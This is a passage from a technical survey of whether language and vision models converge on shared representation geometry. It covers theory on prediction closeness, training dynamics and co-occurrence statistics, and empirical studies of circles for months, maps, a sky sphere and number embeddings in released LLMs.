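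Real models never make identical predictions, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations. They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives rare outcomes little weight. Suppose one model gives three outputs probabilities of 99.8%, 0.15% and 0.05%, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.001, but the log ratio between the two rare outputs changes from 1.1 to −1.1. Roeder and colleagues' proof depends on these log ratios.

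Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that make nearly the same predictions from very different representations. In the first model, the representations of inputs with the same label cluster near that label's vector. The second model has the same clusters and label vectors in a shuffled arrangement. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident and their predictions more alike, without moving the input representations. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which would be 1 if an invertible linear map related them, never rose above 0.001.

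Something similar happened in trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the runs was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well but did not make nearly equal predictions.

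The danger is probably smaller for the months than for labels like these. In a sentence such as "The meeting is on 3", many months are plausible continuations, so getting their relative probabilities wrong noticeably raises a language model's loss. Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter distance between predictions that, when small enough, does guarantee similar representations up to a linear map. This distance compares log probabilities, so it also counts errors on rare outputs. But the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of dimensions, and even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. On a synthetic task, networks with wider layers were closer on this distance and had more similar representations, which modestly supports the capacity pressure.

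### How training picks one geometry

A model's outputs don't determine how its representation is stretched, so whether different models agree on distances depends on which of the equally good solutions training reaches. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training arrives at one of these solutions in a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another.

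The simplest version has a single number as input. The encoder multiplies it by e, the decoder multiplies the result by w, and the reconstruction is perfect whenever we = 1. Any non-zero e will do. In the limit of infinitely small training steps, known as gradient flow, e² − w² keeps its initial value λ throughout training. Setting w = 1/e gives

e² = ½[λ + √(λ² + 4)]

A run that starts with an imbalance of 1.5 ends with e² = 2, and one that starts with −1.5 ends with e² = 0.5. In several dimensions, each direction has its own imbalance. If a run starts with 1.5 in one direction and −1.5 in another, it ends with squared distances scaled four times as much in the first direction as in the second, whatever the data.

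More data therefore does not help. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders by gradient descent with small steps and compared them on nearest neighbours, distances and CKA. None of the 48 pairs reached the required agreement on any measure at any finite sample size, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of infinite data. Pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards if the researchers added weight decay, forced the decoder to be the transpose of the encoder, or started from very small weights. These changes remove or limit the imbalance. Karkada and colleagues' assumption that word and context vectors start as rotated copies of each other has the same effect for word embeddings.

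Nonlinear image networks only partly matched the theory. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances when trained on 250,000 images. Without it, all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours, contrary to the prediction. The initial imbalance measurably affected distances in these networks, but did much less damage than in the linear model.

The randomness of ordinary training can also select a geometry. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a stack of trainable linear layers between two fixed linear maps, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs and learn to predict the same noisy targets. They may also differ in width, depth and fixed maps. Because their layers can be stretched, almost all of their optimal solutions have different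 geometries.

Stochastic gradient descent takes finite steps based on random samples, which to a first approximation adds a penalty on the average squared gradient. The squared gradient for a layer's weights is the squared size of the incoming activations times the squared size of the returning error signal. A stretch enlarges one and shrinks the other, so the total penalty is smallest at one particular balance. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at this minimum every layer of both networks has the same geometry, up to rotation and overall scale, but they do not prove that training always reaches it.

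This cause differs from all three pressures. The competing solutions compute the same function, so neither more tasks nor greater capacity favours one of them, and Ziyin and Chuang regard them as equally simple. The result also fails under gradient flow, when a network stalls at a saddle point, when large training steps make the required solution unstable, or when each dataset contains information that the other lacks. It fails too if the two networks have to predict different linear transformations of the same targets, and an image model and a language model usually have entirely different targets.

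Weight decay breaks the agreement in Ziyin and Chuang's linear model but produces it in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder. These results are compatible because weight decay balances the sizes of weights, which depend on the units of the input. If one network receives a feature in units a tenth as large, the numbers are ten times bigger, and it needs weights a tenth of the size to produce the same output. Shi and colleagues' paired runs receive data in the same units, so weight decay leads them to the same geometry, whereas Ziyin and Chuang's networks receive data in different coordinates and end up with different geometries.

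### When the objectives differ

Let r be the rate at which two items co-occur divided by the rate expected by chance. InfoNCE leads to inner products equal to log r, up to a constant. The approximation to word2vec gives 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is M⋆ written in terms of r. The spectral contrastive loss, another contrastive objective, gives r itself. All three increase with r, but they space the values differently.

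Any function of r keeps the months' translation symmetry, so the eigenvectors of all three tables are the same waves. Only the eigenvalues differ, and they set the radii of the circles. Changing the objective can therefore change the distances between months while preserving the waves.

Shi and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified world with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, an InfoNCE learner and a spectral contrastive learner agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. If two inputs have squared distance D for the InfoNCE learner, their squared distance for the spectral learner is

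2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the objective distinguishes similar from dissimilar pairs. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The spectral learner compresses the larger distances, so nearest neighbours stay the same while CKA remains below 1 even with unlimited data. By contrast, lowering the temperature of an InfoNCE learner only rescales its distances.

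Learners may need a great deal of data to reach even the same order of distances. In simulations of this world, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of distances among eight inputs with up to 270 million examples, but 94 pairs did with 17 billion. The theorem also explains little about released image and language models, because Shi and colleagues found that such a bend in the distances accounts for almost none of the mismatch between those models.

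### When the observations differ

The PMI argument fails if one kind of observation merges events that another keeps separate. Suppose robins and crows are equally common, but robins appear near gardens at three times the chance rate and crows at the chance rate. An image learner can assign a PMI of 1.10 to robins and gardens and a PMI of 0 to crows and gardens. If every writer uses the word "bird" for both, the text learner has a single pair, bird and garden, which co-occurs at twice the chance rate and has a PMI of 0.69. Rotating the text learner's representation cannot recover the distinction between robins and crows.

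Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that representations of two kinds of data can become only as similar as the information they share allows. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of image models.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) extends the theory to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give the two members of a positive pair similar vectors, and a second term in its objective stops it from giving every input the same vector. Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation if their positive pairs link the same underlying states of the world with the same probabilities. As in the PMI argument, a one-to-one observation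 only renames the states, so both learners solve the same problem.

The theorem also requires the optimal solution to be unique up to rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for JEPAs whose k coordinates must be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The solution is then the k strongest eigenvectors of the normalised table of positive-pair probabilities, provided the next eigenvalue is strictly smaller. In the worked example of the months, equal variance would give the large and small circles the same radius instead of a ratio of 2:1, so a JEPA and a word embedding model could learn the same waves but different distances between months.

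If the two tables of positive pairs differ, the mismatch after the best rotation is at most proportional to the difference between the tables, divided by the gap between the k-th eigenvalue and the next. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the mismatch never exceeded 18% of this bound.

Observations also contain details that have no counterpart in the other kind of data, such as a caption's exact wording or a photograph's viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish good views, which are separate observations of one scene, from bad views, which are altered copies of one observation. Two captions by different people share only the scene, while two fragments of one caption also share its wording. A JEPA trained on such fragments will encode the wording if they preserve it better than they preserve the weakest scene feature the model would otherwise encode. If r of the k dimensions encode such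 details, the average squared error after the best rotation is at least 2r, compared with 2k for unrelated representations.

Next-word prediction is a bad-view method in this theory because the beginning of a document and its continuation share an author, a style and a topic. To test the theory, Balestriero and LeCun trained text models on captions and other text attached to web images and compared them with the image model DINOv2. They measured similarity by mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) with ten neighbours. A good-view JEPA reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-word prediction on the same corpus needed 900 million to reach 0.111. Their best text model, with 109 million parameters, reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B.

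These results are good evidence that the choice of positive pairs affects agreement, since the corpus was the same. They do not demonstrate the theorem, which predicts a score of 1. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, so it is itself a bad-view model, and most captions describe only part of a picture.

### A model of reality or a statistic of the data

Critics of the PRH also dispute what these arguments would establish if every assumption held. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of Gram matrices to measure it, but objects that the PMI argument arrives only at a co-occurrence statistic of whatever process generated the data. The mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind that process. The paper draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy to propose that images and language correspond because human practices connect them, within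 physical limits. On this account, the shared geometry reflects those practices at a particular time and will change as they do.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that showing two models organise their inputs in the same way does not determine what their internal states are about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light, correlation alone cannot settle whether it represents dogs or "dogs or horses in bad light". If two models shared such a state, their agreement would not settle the question either. They think an answer would require studying how later parts of a model use the state and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

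Huh and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They note that an "event" in their argument can simply be a label linking observations that belong together, and that the joint distribution of these labels could itself be the platonic reality. On this reading, the PRH predicts a shared statistical model, regardless of what lies behind it. Landau and Keren consider that claim defensible, but point out that Huh and colleagues also connect the PRH to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer to the truth about the world over time. Agreement between models supports convergent realism much less strongly than it supports the claim about a shared statistical model.

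The modest reading fits the mathematics better. The proofs require the co-occurrence tables to match, regardless of whether physics, human habits or a shared source of data made them match. The distinction matters in practice when a corpus departs from the world it describes, as in the Wikipedia sample where the co-occurrence of star names had almost no relation to the stars' positions in the sky.

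## The same shapes in released models

None of the proofs covers a full transformer, so only observation can settle whether large language models have the predicted shapes. Researchers feed words into released models and examine how the resulting vectors are arranged. Most studies examine each model separately and find the same type of shape in each. Very few compare the distances between vectors in one model with those in another.

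### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the best-known circles without looking specifically for calendar terms. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises an SAE for using several vectors at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many vectors that point in different directions in the same plane. They grouped vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components.

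In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, separate groups arranged the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. For the years, the word-statistics theory predicts an open horseshoe, which can look much like a circle with a gap. In Mistral 7B, the method found circles for weekdays and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use the circles in calendar arithmetic.

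Plotting two unrelated features could also spread points over a plane, so Engels and colleagues called a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent coordinates or into two parts that are never active together. A circle passes both tests, since every point on it has at least one non-zero coordinate and knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. On numerical versions of these tests, the weekday points looked less reducible than typical groups did.

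The calendar order is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. If we ignore starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve months in about 20 million. But two such plots have only the order in common, so they show that both models have the same type of shape without showing whether its proportions match.

Plots of these circles often include a curve joining the points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the curve between two weekdays represents anything in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Engels and colleagues had found that an early hour moves a weekday's vector toward the previous day and a late hour moves it toward the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated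 to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vectors about as far.

They also collected nearly 50,000 passages of web text that end in a weekday. The vectors formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Changing the preceding words shifted all seven weekdays together without rotating the ring. They then altered a weekday's vector slightly in an early layer and measured the effect on a late layer. The effect was smallest near the seven weekdays and largest between them. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern, though in GPT-2 XL it was clearest for changes along the ring.

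The common shape is therefore an arrangement of seven points, with no sign so far of a continuous circle. This fits the word-statistics theory, which assigns positions only to words that exist. If there are words for the times in between, they can fill the gaps. Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 calendar dates as a single word, and the Wikipedia embeddings of those dates followed the predicted curves throughout the year.

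### Theory, Wikipedia and Gemma side by side

The same team ran the most direct test of whether word statistics predict the hidden states of a large language model. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and took the hidden state at the last token. They then compared plots and Gram matrices for the theory's prediction, the embeddings computed from Wikipedia counts, and Gemma's hidden states. All three show a loop for the months and a rippled open curve for the years 1700 to 2020.

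The theory's match with the Wikipedia embeddings is less surprising than its match with Gemma, because the team fitted the theory's rate of decline to the same counts that produce the embeddings. The fit did not use Gemma, so Gemma's agreement with the predicted curve is better evidence for the theory. However, the team judged that agreement by eye and gave no score for it. The comparison shows the same type of shape, with the slow waves strongest in each case, but only suggests that the distances match as well.

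Gemma's Gram matrix for the years also has bright stripes parallel to the diagonal, which the theory does not predict. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens and get similar hidden states. The stripes come from this overlap in tokens rather than from how often the years appear together in text.

US states show a similar pattern. Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence among the 48 contiguous states falls exponentially with distance on the map, and chose the formula's two constants by eye. They compared the predicted components with those of Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-parameter model that turns each text into a single vector. In all of them, the leading components vary slowly across the country. But the team first had to discard Gemma 2 2B's strongest component, because it separated states whose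 names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The trained models' full Gram matrices also contain signals unrelated to geography.

Word embeddings and language models differ in how they represent the ambiguous word "May". In the Wikipedia embeddings, it sits off the circle formed by the other months, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. The same distortion appears when a language model receives only the word "May", and it persists through all the layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular.

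The theory does not explain this correction, which makes the similarity between two models' month vectors depend on which layers a researcher compares. May could be displaced in the same way in both models' embedding tables, while in their deeper hidden states, given a clear prompt, the months could form a circle with May in its proper place.

### Maps and timelines

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and headlines through Llama-2 and Pythia models and took the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these hidden states to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives the probes' R² at 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe accounts for, measured here on names it was not trained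 on.

| | World | USA | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Larger models had more accurate maps and timelines, and the six Pythia models did markedly worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the amount of training text explains the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, hardly improved on the linear ones.

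A good probe score is weak evidence about geometry, and Gurnee and Tegmark give an example of how it could mislead. Suppose a model has one direction for each country, all at right angles, and places every city on its country's direction. All countries are then equally far apart, so the model contains no map. A probe could still predict each city's approximate latitude by weighting each direction by its country's latitude, which the probe learns from its training labels.

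To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training and then used the probe to predict where its places were. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were nearer to the true location than the place's own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. For Llama-2 70B, the error on world places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call the spatial result weak evidence that the models themselves contain the layout, since a hierarchy of regional features that cross borders could also produce it.

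Stronger evidence came from giving the probe only the largest principal components. The probe needed a few dozen components or fewer to predict the order of places and dates accurately, far fewer than it needed to predict their exact values. The layout must therefore account for a good deal of the variation in the hidden states, as the word-statistics theory predicts for slow waves. However, the first several components mostly separated types of name, such as cities from landmarks.

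A probe fitted to one model does not directly compare it with another, but a shared target sets a minimum on their agreement. If two probes have R² values of a and b on the same places, the correlation between their predictions is at least

√(ab) − √((1 − a)(1 − b))

For world places, the values for the 7B and 70B models give a minimum agreement of 0.79. For New York City, the formula gives a negative number, so those scores are compatible with no agreement. The minimum applies only to the two coordinates that the probes extract, out of 4,096 in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger. The probes establish that both models carry the same readable property, but not that their representations are the same up to a linear map, which would cover every coordinate.

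A linear probe for dates also misses any curve that the dates follow. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a method that fits several smooth functions of the date at once, each predictable by a linear probe. For songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, the method recovers a curve through the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. It also fits a similar surface to places in the United States. These results agree with the rippled curves in Gemma 2 2B, but they come from only one model.

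### The night sky

The widest comparison of one shape across model families is *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026). It covers seven open models: two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.3, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral Large 2, GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b. Berdnikov and Liokumovich put each of 188 celestial objects (85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and collected each model's hidden state at the end of each sentence.

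They reduced the hidden states to their top eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' true positions on a sphere. They tested the map by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the seven models, the best layers gave R² values of 0.65 to 0.85 and median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

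The evidence favours a sphere over a flat star chart. A flat chart has an edge where one coordinate jumps, even though objects on either side of the edge are neighbours in the sky, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no trace of that coordinate in the models. An object's distance from the centre of the sphere depended mostly on its type, with constellations further out than stars, and did not follow its real distance from Earth.

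The sky was much harder to decode from the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, in this test, yet when the researchers asked it for coordinates directly, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. The other models' explicit answers were also far more accurate than the positions decoded from their spheres, so what a model knows shouldn't be equated with the geometry of its representations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere is for.

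The sphere also depends heavily on the question. Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking Llama-2 for a place's location made little difference to the map, but for the stars, sentences on other subjects, such as "the temperature of X is", left almost no signal in the top eight components. One possible reason is that the hidden states came from the point where the model was about to name a neighbour. Objects with the same neighbours have similar answers, which would make their hidden states similar at that point, so the sphere may partly reflect similarities between the answers.

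*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reanalyses the same hidden states to look for the full series of spherical harmonics that its theory predicts. The visible sphere is only the first block of that series. Five of the seven models have the blocks in the predicted order. This is still similarity in the type of shape, but it is a stricter standard than a visible sphere because the order of the harmonics must also match.

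In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity between the objects' positions in the first block and in the real sky was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled. For the second block it was 0.73, compared with 0.17 with shuffling. The angle between objects accounted for only about half of the variation in the model's Gram matrix.

The paper also compares Mistral Large 2 with four stargazing guides. Similarity declines with angle in both, and the two curves correlate at 0.95. The guides gave a much rougher sphere than the model, but simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind, roughly 4 to 8 million words, would give one as clear. A large model's training data plausibly contains that much. But the researchers chose these four books from 24 because their word counts followed positions in the sky, so the match shows that some text contains the pattern,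 not that astronomy text generally does.

### Numbers

Numbers allow a stricter comparison than days of the week or months, because a model with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999 provides a thousand points to compare instead of seven or twelve. Several teams have found that the positions of these points vary in repeating waves as the numbers increase. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same place in its cycle, so it encodes the last digit, and one that repeats every 100 encodes the last two digits.

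Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described such periodic components and found them similar across models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that models place numbers on a helix, where a number's angle gives its remainder and its position along the axis gives its size. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, recovered a number's last digit (its value modulo 10) with high accuracy.

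The three results are consistent, but they establish different things. The periodic components and the helix establish a type of shape. Recovering digits establishes only a shared readable property, because the last digit can be read from more than one shape. It could be read from a circle of period 10, or from ten clusters, one for each digit, all equally far apart, so that 3 is no closer to 4 than to 8.

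According to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), none of these studies measured how closely the number representations of different models match. The paper compares them across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. It first applies representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the number tokens in the models' embedding tables, using 1,000 random tokens that all eight vocabularies share as a baseline.

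In every pair of models, within and across families, the numbers had a higher RSA score than the random tokens. Some models matched the others less well, especially in the Phi family. This is the only observation so far that compares the distances within one language model to those within another, separately trained one. It is evidence that the models' number representations match up to rotation and scale, though correlations below 1 leave room for differences. The baseline is also loose, because random tokens are a mixture of word endings, names and verbs, while numbers are a single ordered family. Another ordered family would have been a better test of whether numbers are special.

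The second comparison used Fourier spectra. For each model, Štefánik and colleagues took the principal components of the number embeddings, computed the strength of every frequency, and listed the strongest. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one. For the top 63 frequencies, every pair scored a perfect 1. A thousand numbers allow about 500 frequencies, so two random lists of 63 would share only about eight.

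The team chose 63 from the results of the comparison, as the longest list length with perfect agreement. Once the lists reach about 250 frequencies, agreement is higher for random tokens than for numbers. A few frequencies carry much of the strength for numbers, so their lists are mostly noise at that length.

Agreement of this kind is spectral convergence, meaning that different models' number embeddings have peaks at the same periods. (Fu and colleagues survey it across a wider range of architectures.) It does not imply that the distances match. Suppose two models both place numbers on one circle of period 10 and another of period 100. In the first model, the circles have radii of 2 and 1, and in the second, 1 and 2. The squared distances from the number 20 are then:

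| | To 21 | To 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model | 0.40 | 1.53 |

The two models have the same frequencies, but 20 is closer to 30 in the first and closer to 21 in the second. Differences in the strengths of shared waves could explain why the Phi models have lower RSA scores even though their top 63 frequencies match those of the other models exactly. Štefánik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

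Their third piece of evidence concerns hidden states. They built a probe that has to use waves. It takes a hidden state x, computes a set of weighted sums u₁, u₂ and so on from it, and gives every candidate number n from 0 to 999 the score

score(n) = the sum over j of uⱼ × aⱼ sin(fⱼn + φⱼ)

The candidate with the highest score is the probe's answer. Training sets the weights in the sums and the strength a, frequency f and phase φ of each wave. The test numbers were not in the probe's training data, so it could not succeed by memorising a separate pattern for each one.

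They used six of the models, with sentences from recipes, medical codes, dated legal documents and word problems. This probe and an earlier sinusoidal design from some of the same researchers exceeded 80% accuracy in all but two cases, and 90% in most. Random guessing would give 0.1%. The low scores came mainly from the first and last layers. A probe trained on all layers but one was also close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer if that layer was an intermediate one.

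In Llama 3.2 1B, number probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic templates, but probes trained on the templates did not work on ordinary sentences. Comparing models only on templates could therefore miss differences that appear in ordinary sentences.

The team fitted a separate probe for each model, so the high accuracies show that all six have the same type of shape, but not that they share the same distances. The fitted probes also point to a difference between models in the intermediate layers, where a few waves usually carry the number but OLMo 2 7B and the largest Phi model spread it over more.

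Štefánik and colleagues then applied the same probe to months and weekdays. They fitted it to all but one item in each list and used it to identify the missing one. It succeeded for 11 of the 12 months in all six models, and for 6 of the 7 weekdays. The failures were always January and Monday, or December and Sunday when the researchers reversed the lists, so the fault probably lies in how the probe handles the first item and not in the models. These results extend the finding of calendar circles to the OLMo and Phi families, again in the sense that the models share a type of shape.

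### Shared text, shared tokens and chosen concepts

Released models' training texts overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the models agree because of the text or because of the world it describes. The New York City results hint at how much the text matters. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those world places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, which any web corpus is likely to cover well. Their New York list came from a city database full of obscure schools, churches and bridges. Locations in New York are as fixed as those elsewhere, but the R² there never exceeded 0.36. Models learn poor maps of places with little text about them, so there is little reason to expect two models' maps of those places to agree.

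Language is part of the same problem. Štefánik and colleagues point out that all their models are centred on English. Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands and write them in two scripts, so a model trained mainly on either language might have a different spectrum.

The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is a separate confound. All eight models in the number comparison give each integer from 0 to 999 its own token. Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so it has no embedding for 735 and could not have been compared on the same terms. The perfect agreement on 63 frequencies is therefore among models that tokenise these integers in the same way. The stripes in Gemma's years and the discarded component in its US states confirm that the tokeniser can visibly affect the geometry.

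Researchers also chose most of these concepts because they already expected the shape. Months, weekdays, dates and map coordinates have a known order, and a probe trained on that order picks up only what agrees with it. The choice of prompts can also favor the expected shape. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with a more varied set of sentences and kept the kinds that gave a clearer sphere. Engels and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they searched an SAE's whole dictionary, though they too picked out the groups that looked like circles. The lower RSA scores for random tokens in Štefánik and colleagues' comparison suggest that the models' geometries match less closely for the rest of the vocabulary than for numbers.

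## Changing the training text

Changing the training text is a strong way to test whether it causes the geometry that models share. Studying released models alone cannot establish this. If word statistics determine the geometry, changing the statistics should change the geometry predictably. Researchers have tried changes ranging from a few entries in a co-occurrence table to whole corpora in different languages.

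### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

Contrary to the simplest prediction, embeddings can place the months in a circle even without data on how often the months appear near one another. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 entries for pairs of months in their Wikipedia table M⋆ to zero, the chance level, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in calendar order (with May again left out of the principal component analysis), and their Gram matrix closely matched the erased entries.

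The abstract describes this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but the team edited only the table. Deleting the sentences would also have lowered the co-occurrence counts between months and other words, and those counts turn out to be what matters.

Word analogies are similarly robust. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted every sentence containing a pair of words from an analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Embeddings trained on the remaining text could still complete the analogy.

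### The season behind the words

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a hidden variable, the time of year. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Many words follow the seasons to some degree, so information about the time of year is spread throughout the co-occurrence table, not only in the entries that pair two months.

In their model, each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its frequency at time of year t is

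P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at zero, falls away on either side and averages zero over the year. Once the season is fixed, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + R(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where R(Δ) is the yearly average of g(u)g(u + Δ). If g is a cosine with a height of 0.8, for example, two words with the same peak season co-occur at 1.32 times the chance rate, and two words with opposite seasons at 0.68 times. Translation symmetry, which the earlier derivation had to assume, follows here from the existence of seasons.

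The model also explains why the deletion has so little effect. Every seasonal word contributes to the slow waves, so their eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion always changes the same 144 entries, out of 625 million in the Wikipedia table. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits an eigenvector's rotation to roughly the size of the change divided by the gap, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly move.

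A small invented case shows the effect. Suppose the months and some other seasonal words are each spread evenly over the year, and every entry in their joint table is cos(2πΔ/12), where Δ is the number of months between two words' peak seasons. The months then form a circle of radius 1. Next, set the months' own block to zero and keep only the two strongest patterns:

| Other seasonal words | Top eigenvalue before | Top eigenvalue after | Radius of the months' circle after |
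|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| 88 | 50 | 49.3 | 0.90 |
| 988 | 500 | 499.9 | 0.99 |

The months remain on a perfect circle in every row, even though the table no longer contains direct information about pairs of months. Erasing the block creates a second pair of patterns with a small negative eigenvalue (about −5.4 with 88 other words). In the full table, these patterns exactly cancel the circle. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the large patterns and drops the small ones, so the circle survives. The choice of 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words therefore matters to the experiment. Karkada and colleagues think the same effect explains why word embeddings with fewer dimensions gave a more faithful map of the US states.

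Real words also differ in many ways unrelated to the seasons, such as gender or number. An extended version of the model gives each word a season and several yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. The seasonal waves and the attributes then occupy separate eigenvectors, so the circle remains.

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the other words' seasonality restores the circle by building small tables containing only the months and a few helper words, again with the months' own entries erased. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in the right order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, produced no clear order. As more seasonal helpers were added, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of helpers. Helpers drawn at random from the vocabulary gave larger errors that fell more slowly.

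The team chose the seasonal words by how closely their embeddings lined up with those of the months, so these words are expected to carry information about the time of year. The full-vocabulary experiment did not involve this selection, so it is better evidence that ordinary English contains enough seasonal words.

The word-statistics explanation becomes more plausible as an account of convergence because two corpora can differ in how often they mention March alongside April and still produce the same circle of months, as long as the rest of their vocabulary follows the seasons in a similar way. This also makes the explanation harder to test with small edits, since flattening the circle would require removing seasonal patterns from the whole text. The experiment computed its embeddings directly from a table, so it does not show how training on altered text would affect a language model.

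### Peaks without remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did train language models on altered text, and they looked at numbers. They separate two kinds of agreement between models:

- **Spectral convergence** is the match between Fourier peaks seen earlier in released models. For models trained on ordinary text, the peaks are at periods 2, 5 and 10.
- **Geometric convergence** means that the embeddings place numbers so that a linear classifier can read off the remainder after division by T. At T = 10, the classifier has to sort 7, 17 and 407 into one class and 8, 18 and 408 into another.

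It is tempting to treat the first as a sign of the second. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period T can be as high as one likes while the best linear classifier does hardly better than guessing. Their proof gives each number n a one-dimensional embedding,

e(n) = A × (remainder of n after division by T) + B × (number of whole times T goes into n)

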